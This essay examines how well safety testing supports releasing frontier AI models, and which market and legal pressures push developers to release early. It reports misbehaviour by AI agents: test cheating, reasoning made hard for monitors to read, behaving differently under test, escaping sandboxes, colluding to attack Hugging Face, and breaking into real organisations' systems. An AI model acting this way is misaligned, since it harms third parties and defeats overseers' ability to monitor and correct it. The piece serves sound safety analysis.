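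| Do warning signs come first? | Logs show many failed attempts before any success | The first sign is a completed attack |
| Can the developer stop it in time? | In drills, staff shut the model down before harm spreads | Harm spreads within minutes, or the weights are public |
| Do copies fail together? | Faults are scattered among unrelated sessions | One fault or message can affect thousands of copies |

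Developers can collect much of this evidence before a general release, through trials, drills and monitored use by a few people. The case for early release may also be stronger for some of a model's abilities than for others. A company might reasonably let everyone use a new model for writing and tax questions while restricting its ability to attack networks, if the restriction holds when people try to get around it.

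## Can current tests show that a model is safe to release?

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues point out that tests are better at revealing a danger than at ruling it out. This is a problem for a company that has to prove a model safe before release, and also for one that prefers to learn from the model's use, because it still needs to know that its first users won't face a disaster.

### How little a clean record proves

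Suppose that each use of a model goes wrong with probability p, whatever happens in the other uses. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Testers who have seen no failures can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, any p that would have made their clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The limit is where

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

and solving for p gives about 3/n, the same rule that limits what a developer can learn from an uneventful release.

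| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

After 3,000 clean trials, a model that people use a billion times a day could still fail a million times a day. These figures are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. But if the failure is a catastrophe, even one failure a day, as in the last row, would be far too many.

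Medicine has the same problem with rare side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators require specialists to use the 3/n rule to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

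Thoroughness matters just as much in AI testing. If testers notice only half of a model's failures, the upper limit on its failure rate doubles to 6/n. A model with no failures noticed in 3,000 trials could then still fail up to two million times a day. Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts, so testers use AI tools to search them. Gioino reports that Alan Chan called the tools investigators used on the Hugging Face agents' records "super, super unreliable".

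### Real use differs from the test sample

The calculation also assumes that testers can draw their trials at random from everything people will do with the model, which they can't. Suppose the model always fails at one kind of use, which accounts for one use in 10,000. Even a random sample of 3,000 would miss it about three times in four, yet it would come up 100,000 times a day. If none of the testers think of this kind of use, they will do worse than a random sample because they won't test it.

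Criminals deliberately look for requests that get past a model's safeguards. Once they find one, they can repeat and share it, so the average failure rate is a poor guide to what they can do. In red teaming, specialists search for the same weaknesses, but they are few and have limited time, especially if the company has shortened the testing period.

The software around a model also affects test results. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test the company built after the attack on Hugging Face to measure how readily a model compromises computer systems during a cyber exercise. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Testing the bare model can therefore greatly overstate the risk to customers, and testing the finished product can understate the risk from the same model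 inside the company.

Andrea Baronchelli told the Science Media Centre that testing AI agents individually doesn't always predict how they will behave together, and that the size of the group can change the outcome.

### Measuring ability

Developers can avoid much of this counting if they can show that a model can't do serious harm. A model that lacks the skills to break into a well-defended network won't do so, however many people ask it to. METR (2026) focused on ability when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because it considered limited ability more important than good behaviour in preventing a catastrophic loss of control over current models.

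METR measures a model's ability on software tasks by its 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. Its estimated time horizon therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating.

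| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success probably overstates that ability, because finding a hidden answer doesn't show that the model could do the work without one. Leaving the cheating out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the spread between the three figures to a bathroom scale that goes from 130 pounds to over 3,000 when its user puts on boots. METR doesn't consider any of the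 figures robust.

Two of these measurements are also beyond the test's range. METR had warned in May 2026 that measurements above about 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Extending that range means writing tasks that take skilled people weeks, and ideally paying people to do them, while developers release new models every few months.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and was below the relevant Critical threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied on scores that OpenAI supplied from other tests and on the long-term trend in AI capability. The conclusion may well be right, but the trend could not have shown whether this model had jumped far ahead of it, and such a jump is what a safety test most needs to catch.

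OpenAI also had to approve METR's report, so the review was not fully independent. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Once a model can do serious harm, its developer has to show that it won't. Much of the evidence comes from monitoring the model's written reasoning.

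OpenAI published mixed safety results when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its instructions, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks it received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls this a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the reasoning.

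OpenAI adds that its monitors failed mostly in tests where it had told the model to avoid them. It still takes the trend seriously and wants ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.

A fall in flags is weaker evidence that Astra behaves better when the monitors may be catching less. The number of flags is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that monitors catch. If flags fall by half, there may be half as many incidents, or just as many with monitors catching half the share they used to. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra behaves better.

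In June, METR said it found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because a company that notices such behaviour would probably notice worse. It said it might become more concerned if later models cheated openly much less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so good behaviour in a test may not continue after release.

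A developer could fairly object that no result would satisfy someone who reasons this way, because misbehaviour counts against a model and good behaviour may be faked. METR answers that outsiders could tell whether good behaviour is genuine if they had deep access to a company's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't provide. This is a strong argument for embedding evaluators in companies, provided they can see how the company trained the model as well as how it behaves.

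### When the testing itself causes harm

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a hidden code. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of them, and some may have no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks escaped their isolated environments, found one another and began looking for ways to trick the scoring program.

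In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and the research group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently more to learn how the scoring worked than to steal answers. The check they were trying to fool wasn't part of OpenAI's version of the test, so the attack did not raise their scores.

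The attack shows that the 3/n calculation can be badly misleading when trials influence each other. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the attack quickly joined in. Thousands of clean trials with isolated agents would have provided little evidence about the risk once agents could exchange messages.

OpenAI had evidence of the problem well before the attack. In late May, a team noticed that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The agents' activity caused an outage in early July, but the people leading the response didn't realise what the messages meant, and testing resumed after repairs. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it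 public.

OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate in hindsight, but it is believable because no such monitoring was running on these tests. Part of the failure, then, was that OpenAI didn't use a tool it already had. The outside investigators can't confirm the estimate because they spent only six days at OpenAI and did not check the company's report.

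The attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into the systems of real organisations, three in total. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, the test machines had internet access, although the models had been told there was none.

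Six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, contained a break-in. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had about an 88 per cent chance of including none of them. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not find them until late July. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

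- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised this in all four of its runs and continued the attack each time.
- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would not be acceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. Its malicious software ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal research model stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic finds the newest model's behaviour somewhat encouraging but warns that the comparison was not controlled. Testers usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Mythos 5 instead mistook the real world for a test. A model that is careful only when it believes its actions are real can do harm whenever it wrongly believes they are not.

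In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, but it later acknowledged that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a task with no permitted solution. Fazl Barez told the Science Media Centre that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the cause, so developers also need evidence from other tests.

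A test can go wrong even when it is set up correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the Institute had deliberately let it access. Giving a model internet access puts other people's systems at risk, but without it testers learn less about how the model would behave online.

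Testing remains worthwhile despite these incidents. It revealed dangerous behaviour that the companies would otherwise have discovered later, perhaps after customers had started using the models. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never intended for release. But containment has to be strong enough for abilities that nobody has measured yet. It is safer to start with a tightly isolated, closely monitored model and make the tests more realistic only as the results justify it.

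### What tests can still establish

Testers such as the UK AI Security Institute let models attack practice networks, known as cyber ranges, and count how many attempts complete the whole attack. If a model succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts, for example, that would prove it has the ability, although its true success rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent.

If the model had failed all 20 times, its success rate could still be almost 14 per cent. At that rate, a criminal who tried 20 times would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A few failures therefore don't justify going without stronger safeguards, though a few successes are enough to justify adding them. Success on a practice network can also overstate the danger if the network lacks the alarms and security staff that would stop a real attack.

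Test results change what developers do. OpenAI classified Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber ability, so it isolated its systems more strictly, monitored the model's work more widely and required an alignment evaluation before internal use. Later the same month, OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results.

Tests can also reduce alarm, as one biology experiment did. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on tasks that together represent making a virus from a known genetic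 sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Similar models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, so those tests were a poor guide to how much AI would help a novice in a laboratory.

But the trial could have missed a real benefit from AI, because so few people finished that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69 per cent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

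The trial ended in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. Two newer models appeared while it was running, and the researchers gave participants access to them. The researchers caution that the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The trial is good evidence about the models it tested, but a developer deciding on a release in December 2026 has long since replaced them. A company could hardly hold back every model for a study this long, but it could start one during a restricted release and widen access when the results arrive.

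### Checking the tests against what happens

The same study suggests that we can check whether safety assessments deserve trust by comparing numerical forecasts with results. Experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) had forecast that 12.0 per cent of the group without AI and 27.0 per cent of the group with it would complete the core tasks. They expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it didn't.

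Developers, outside evaluators and critics could do this for every release. Each would register the probability of particular harms within, say, six months, and an independent body would score the forecasts afterwards. A common measure is the Brier score,

(f − o)<sup>2</sup>

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower averages are better.

Suppose a developer gives every release a 2 per cent chance of a serious incident, and a critic gives every release 20 per cent. After 20 releases, the developer has the better score if there were two incidents or fewer; otherwise the critic does. Even if the critic's 20 per cent is exactly right, the developer has about a one in five chance of scoring better. Scoring could therefore take many years to show which forecaster is more accurate about serious harm, and it is useless for extinction.

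A company could check its tests much sooner against common failures than against rare ones. Before a release, it could use the tests to predict how many ways past the safeguards people will find in the first month, or how many unauthorised actions its agents will take in a million sessions. If the predictions were right to within a factor of two or three for several consecutive models, the tests would deserve some trust for harms of that kind. If they were wrong by a factor of a hundred, nobody should rely on the same tests for anything rarer.

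Assessors could also practise on models with known faults. One team would train a hidden fault into each of 20 models, and another would try to find the faults without being told what they are. If it found 8, its tests would catch about 40 per cent of such faults, and the limit after n clean trials would be about 7.5/n. Artificial faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, so the true limit could be higher.

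## What pushes developers to release anyway

A company may know that its tests prove little and still release a model, because it expects a competitor to release one first if it waits. This can happen even when everyone involved would prefer to be careful.

### A race between two careful teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

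c − s

and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that teams usually differ so much in ability that cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

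In one example, two teams have µ = 1.5 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.67 percentage points, which adds about 0.0067 to its expected payoff. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs a 1 per cent risk of disaster, which subtracts 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting safety, and so does its rival. Both keep cutting until s = 0.75, where a further cut would lose them as much as it gains.

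The chance of disaster is then 25 per cent. Each team's prospects also fall from 0.5 to 0.375, so both would be better off if they could make a binding commitment to complete safety.

The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
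| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

The teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to stay in contention. If every team's capability is known to all, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, because at any higher level the second team could overtake it by dropping all precautions.

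More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With an enmity of 0.5 and the importance of capability (µ) set at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Jakub Pachocki has proposed that developers publish comparable measures of their models' capability. The result about information suggests this could make the race more dangerous if companies use the figures only to see how close their rivals are. But Armstrong and his co-authors add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower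 pace. So publishing capability figures probably helps if developers are checking each other's compliance with an agreement, but may do harm if they have no agreement.

### Does the model fit today's companies?

The model's assumption that precautions slow developers down fits the industry well, since a rival can launch during a month of testing. Its assumption of a single winner fits badly, because the leading companies keep overtaking each other and a company in second place can still earn billions. Losing is therefore less harmful than in the model, which should reduce the pressure to release early.

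The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which makes the real situation look safer than it is. In reality, any of several companies could cause one, including with an AI system it never meant to release. The model's teams choose their level of safety only once, whereas real companies can respond to each other and might learn to cooperate.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment. When neither firm is ahead, both pause if their capabilities are only slightly beyond what safety research can handle, but race if they are far beyond it. A likely reason is that each further step adds less risk than the one before, so a firm already in great danger has less to gain from stopping. If that is right, companies are most likely to agree to slow down early, while their capabilities are still close to what safety research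 can handle.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence of how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants played a game of at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Unsafe choices paid more immediately and moved a player ahead faster, but made a setback more likely if that player won or tied. Participants' unsafe choices depended more on the state of the race than on the level of risk or their own attitude to risk.

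The experiment had no company boards, engineers or regulators, and the setback hit only the player who took the risk. A real developer can pass much of the damage on to others, which gives it even more reason to be careless.

### Six days or two months

In the earlier break-even example, an assessment had a 1 per cent chance of preventing a $100 billion loss, and each month of delay cost $0.5 billion. A delay of up to two months would therefore be worthwhile for society. A company that bears only 10 per cent of the loss expects to save $0.1 billion, which justifies about six days of delay at the same monthly cost.

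The gap is wider if part of the cost of delay is business that moves to a rival. If this accounts for $0.3 billion of the $0.5 billion a month, the delay costs society only $0.2 billion a month, because the rival gains what the company loses. The delay is then worthwhile for society for up to five months, but the company still stops delaying after six days.

These numbers are invented, but the monthly cost is realistic for a leading developer. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus. That averages $5.6 billion a month, so a delay that cut sales by 9 per cent would cost the company about $0.5 billion a month.

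*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of a potential disaster does little to deter a company from launching if a competitor is about to cause the same disaster, even though the company's owners would be among the victims. In ordinary investment theory, waiting becomes more attractive as mistakes become more expensive. But waiting can't protect a company from a disaster that a competitor would cause anyway, and the profit goes to whoever launches first.

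### Short leads

Amodei wrote in November that leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months, according to figures from the research institute Epoch AI cited in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A six-week delay uses up about a third of a four-month lead.

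Customers notice which developer has the best models. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter of 2026, when many users disliked its recent models and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145 to 45 per cent. After Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, he considered Anthropic's models clearly the best again, at least until OpenAI's next release.

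Old models also lose their value quickly. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports, and OpenAI had cut its prices fivefold in July. The 80 per cent figure somewhat overstates the revenue a company would lose by delaying a release, because many customers use whichever model is newest. Some would have kept paying for the previous model if the new one had arrived two months later.

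### Revenue and shareholders

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It had warned investors in its prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, according to Yeni Şafak. According to the CBS News report *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, it also acknowledged that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Such warnings are partly a legal formality and don't prove that Anthropic will cut its testing short, but they show that the company expects caution to put it at a commercial disadvantage.

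Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak, nearly 13 times its annualized revenue in early 2026. It owes this money however well its models sell. NDTV Profit, in *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, points out that Anthropic's income depends on how much customers use the models, so slower growth could leave it short of cash and at risk of defaulting.

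A delay of a few months wouldn't bankrupt the company. Mowshowitz notes that it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Two months without any sales would reduce its revenue by about $11 billion. Falling behind for years would endanger its finances, so it could afford a short delay much more easily than repeated long ones.

Anthropic's shareholders can't force a release by voting, because the founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. But shareholders can sell their stock, which would reduce the value of employees' shares and make it harder for the company to raise money. In *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*, Straight Arrow News predicted that analysts might call the company slow and too safe if OpenAI released a stronger model.

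So far there is little evidence that investors punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning it announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, according to Tech Trenches, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Some investors may welcome caution. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that misbehaving models raise doubts about whether AI companies can grow.

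OpenAI may avoid this pressure for a while. The Los Angeles Times reports that Altman signalled the company would not go ahead with its own listing amid mounting safety risks. Yeni Şafak instead reports that OpenAI is waiting until 2027 to see how the market receives its rivals.

### Governments that want speed

Trump's rejection of a slowdown and the hostile reaction in Chinese state media give a company that delays for safety less reason to expect a law that would make its competitors do the same. The company therefore has to assume that they will carry on, although neither reaction forces it to release anything.

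The American position includes some support for caution. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the government and leading developers agreed to in September, recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Lotz also reports that calls for new restrictions were growing by late November, with the balance of power in Washington about to shift. If companies expect binding rules within a year, they have less to lose by waiting, because the rules will soon slow their rivals as well.

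### When restraint looks like a cartel

Armstrong and his co-authors recommend agreements, joint projects and even mergers to make a race less dangerous. Competition law exists partly to prevent such arrangements between rivals. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or hold back innovation. A 1984 law that covers some joint research gives only partial protection.

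Amodei wrote that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on pace, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Within days, four consumers quoted both statements in a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) of illegally agreeing to slow AI (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The lawsuit doesn't show that an agreement existed, but it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing release dates with each other.

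Companies also have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The government withdrew its guidelines in December 2024. Regulators later asked for comments on new ones, but AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that they had issued none after the comment period closed in May 2026. According to an analysis it cites, even a restricted release like Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected partners a powerful model to look for security flaws, could violate antitrust law.

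The companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so they could slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse, but favours structured talks on AI safety.

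Suspicion of agreements to delay releases is reasonable, because companies that are allowed to decide together how fast to improve their products could also use the time to keep prices high. But competition law doesn't stop one company from delaying its own model or Congress from passing safety rules for all of them. The legal risk is therefore a poor excuse for releasing an unsafe model, though it does give good reason to prefer public rules to private agreements.

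### What employees stand to lose

Much of the pay at AI companies is in shares, so the people who test a model may become richer if it launches on time. They may also lose shares by leaving early. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He told Mills (2026), for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he would have had to stay for six months before any of his shares vested. He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

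In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. The "right to warn" letter followed in June. California has since passed SB 53, which protects certain employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers.

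These changes make it safer to report a danger but don't reduce employees' financial interest in a launch. An employee whose shares would gain $1 million from a successful launch could, without lying, let that interest affect her judgment by giving an ambiguous test result the benefit of the doubt. A company could reduce the conflict by paying its safety testers in cash, or in shares they can sell only years later.

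### Permission to follow a rival

Some developers' safety frameworks make allowances for competition. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release makes the world more dangerous and limits how much its own safeguards can help. It promises to first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

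The argument is fairly good for some kinds of misuse. If a rival's public model already gives criminals detailed instructions for an attack, refusing to give the same instructions prevents little. The argument is much weaker for accidents. A rival's careless release doesn't make OpenAI's own agents less likely to escape, and a second poorly controlled model adds to the danger.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival should prevent companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it would still in effect let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. If most companies' safeguards scored 80 out of 100 and one careless company released a dangerous model at 40, a rule like OpenAI's would let all the others drop to 41, but no further. The rule also depends heavily on OpenAI's judgement of a rival's safeguards, most of which it can't inspect.

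Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. In February 2026, it dropped that promise for cases in which it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. One reason is that some safeguards may be difficult or impossible unless the whole industry acts together, according to the blogger eido-askayo's (2026) summary of the policy in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace.

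By Amodei's own account, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a pause that depends on one developer having a large lead might seldom happen. Anthropic has also pledged to slow down if every rival does the same, but Tech Trenches calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept" because one of the rivals will never slow down.

Mowshowitz found a similar attitude in Anthropic's prospectus. The company accepts embedded evaluators whether or not other developers do, but it wants the rest of its pacing plan to apply to the whole industry. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve AI.

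Anthropic has sometimes done more than these clauses require, as with the six-week training delay. But outsiders can only hold a company to what it has promised, and both frameworks now commit the companies to less when the temptation to release is greatest.

### A race to the top?

Amodei believes that competition can also make companies safer. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a leading company shows that a responsible practice works, and market pressure leads others to adopt it. For example, when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

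He concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that a leading company speeds up the whole field. He does not say how many practices have spread this way or how much they have improved safety.

In the best-documented recent case, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, and Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI, as Alberto recounts. The companies have delivered less than they promised. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators don't have the full access of an employee, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Karpf adds that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, are effective because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose large fines.

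Critics also object that Anthropic pushes other developers to move faster. Mowshowitz thinks the company's progress draws them towards superintelligence as well as towards safer practices, and that even Anthropic's own practices are far from adequate. A commenter in the online discussion *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* makes the milder claim that another serious competitor makes OpenAI more likely to hurry, though probably not by much.

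The racing model gives a rough idea of what such a company would have to achieve. If a third team enters the two-team race with µ = 1.5, an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 25 to 50 per cent. To bring it back to 25 per cent, the newcomer would have to reduce the enmity between all three teams to about 0.67. It could also change the technology so that precautions take less time, which is one of the better arguments for publishing safety research.

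Anthropic's early history shows that one company's restraint can do little to prevent a race. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, partly because it didn't want to start one. The race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Customers, courts and insurers

Business customers can take their money elsewhere. Two customers without long-term contracts provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises Amodei's view that businesses want models they can control and understand.

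The same customers may leave for a more capable model, so they push companies to release quickly as well as carefully. Customers also have little reason to care about harm to strangers.

Liability makes the company pay for some of that harm. In the earlier example, raising its share of the loss from 10 to 50 per cent would extend the delay it accepts from six days to a month. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability isn't enough without regulation. A company can pay only so much, and after a worldwide catastrophe there might be no working court to order payment.

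*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophic risks. An insurer gains nothing from an early launch, so it could insist on minimum safeguards that a racing company would skip. If a month of testing lowered the premium by more than the delay cost, even a company that cared only about profit would do the testing. But insurers usually set premiums from records of past losses, and none exist for AI catastrophes. Insurers might charge so much that nobody could release a useful model, or so little that developers would behave as before.

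### Employees who resign

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. Several other senior safety researchers left that year with similar complaints. Leike soon joined Anthropic, so OpenAI lost an expert to a competitor with a better reputation for safety, which is how Amodei's race to the top is supposed to work.

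Coxon's case fits less well, because he left OpenAI for Anthropic and then left Anthropic too. Mint, in *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". He had worked on pretraining at the two companies for three years. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a rival, but he expected competitive pressure to lead to cut corners and skipped oversight steps. He also thought that people sometimes used an excessive fear of OpenAI or China to justify pushing ahead, which describes what the racing model calls enmity.

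*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views, and Amodei published his call for a slowdown three days after the interview with Mills. The two events may be connected, though Amodei had other reasons to write, including the attack on Hugging Face.

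A resignation can also weaken caution inside a company. If the most worried tenth of a team leaves, those who remain will be less worried on average and may object less often. Resignations probably do the most good when the person leaving can tell outsiders something specific, or when the company can't easily replace them.

### Which side is winning?

A company's decisions reveal more when it is behind than when it is ahead. In the racing model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, a team with a long lead can take precautions even if it cares only about winning. Anthropic's policy also makes it easier to pause from a strong position. In a post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei said that holding back the company's Mythos model from February to June 2026 probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This was a real sacrifice, but the racing model allows for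 a leader to make one.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence against the model of competitive pressure, since it came within about a week of the release of Claude Opus 5.5, when OpenAI had a strong reason to hurry. But an agent that ignores its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to withhold it. The evidence would be stronger if a company held back a model that its customers wanted and that endangered only other people, while a rival was already selling the same ability.

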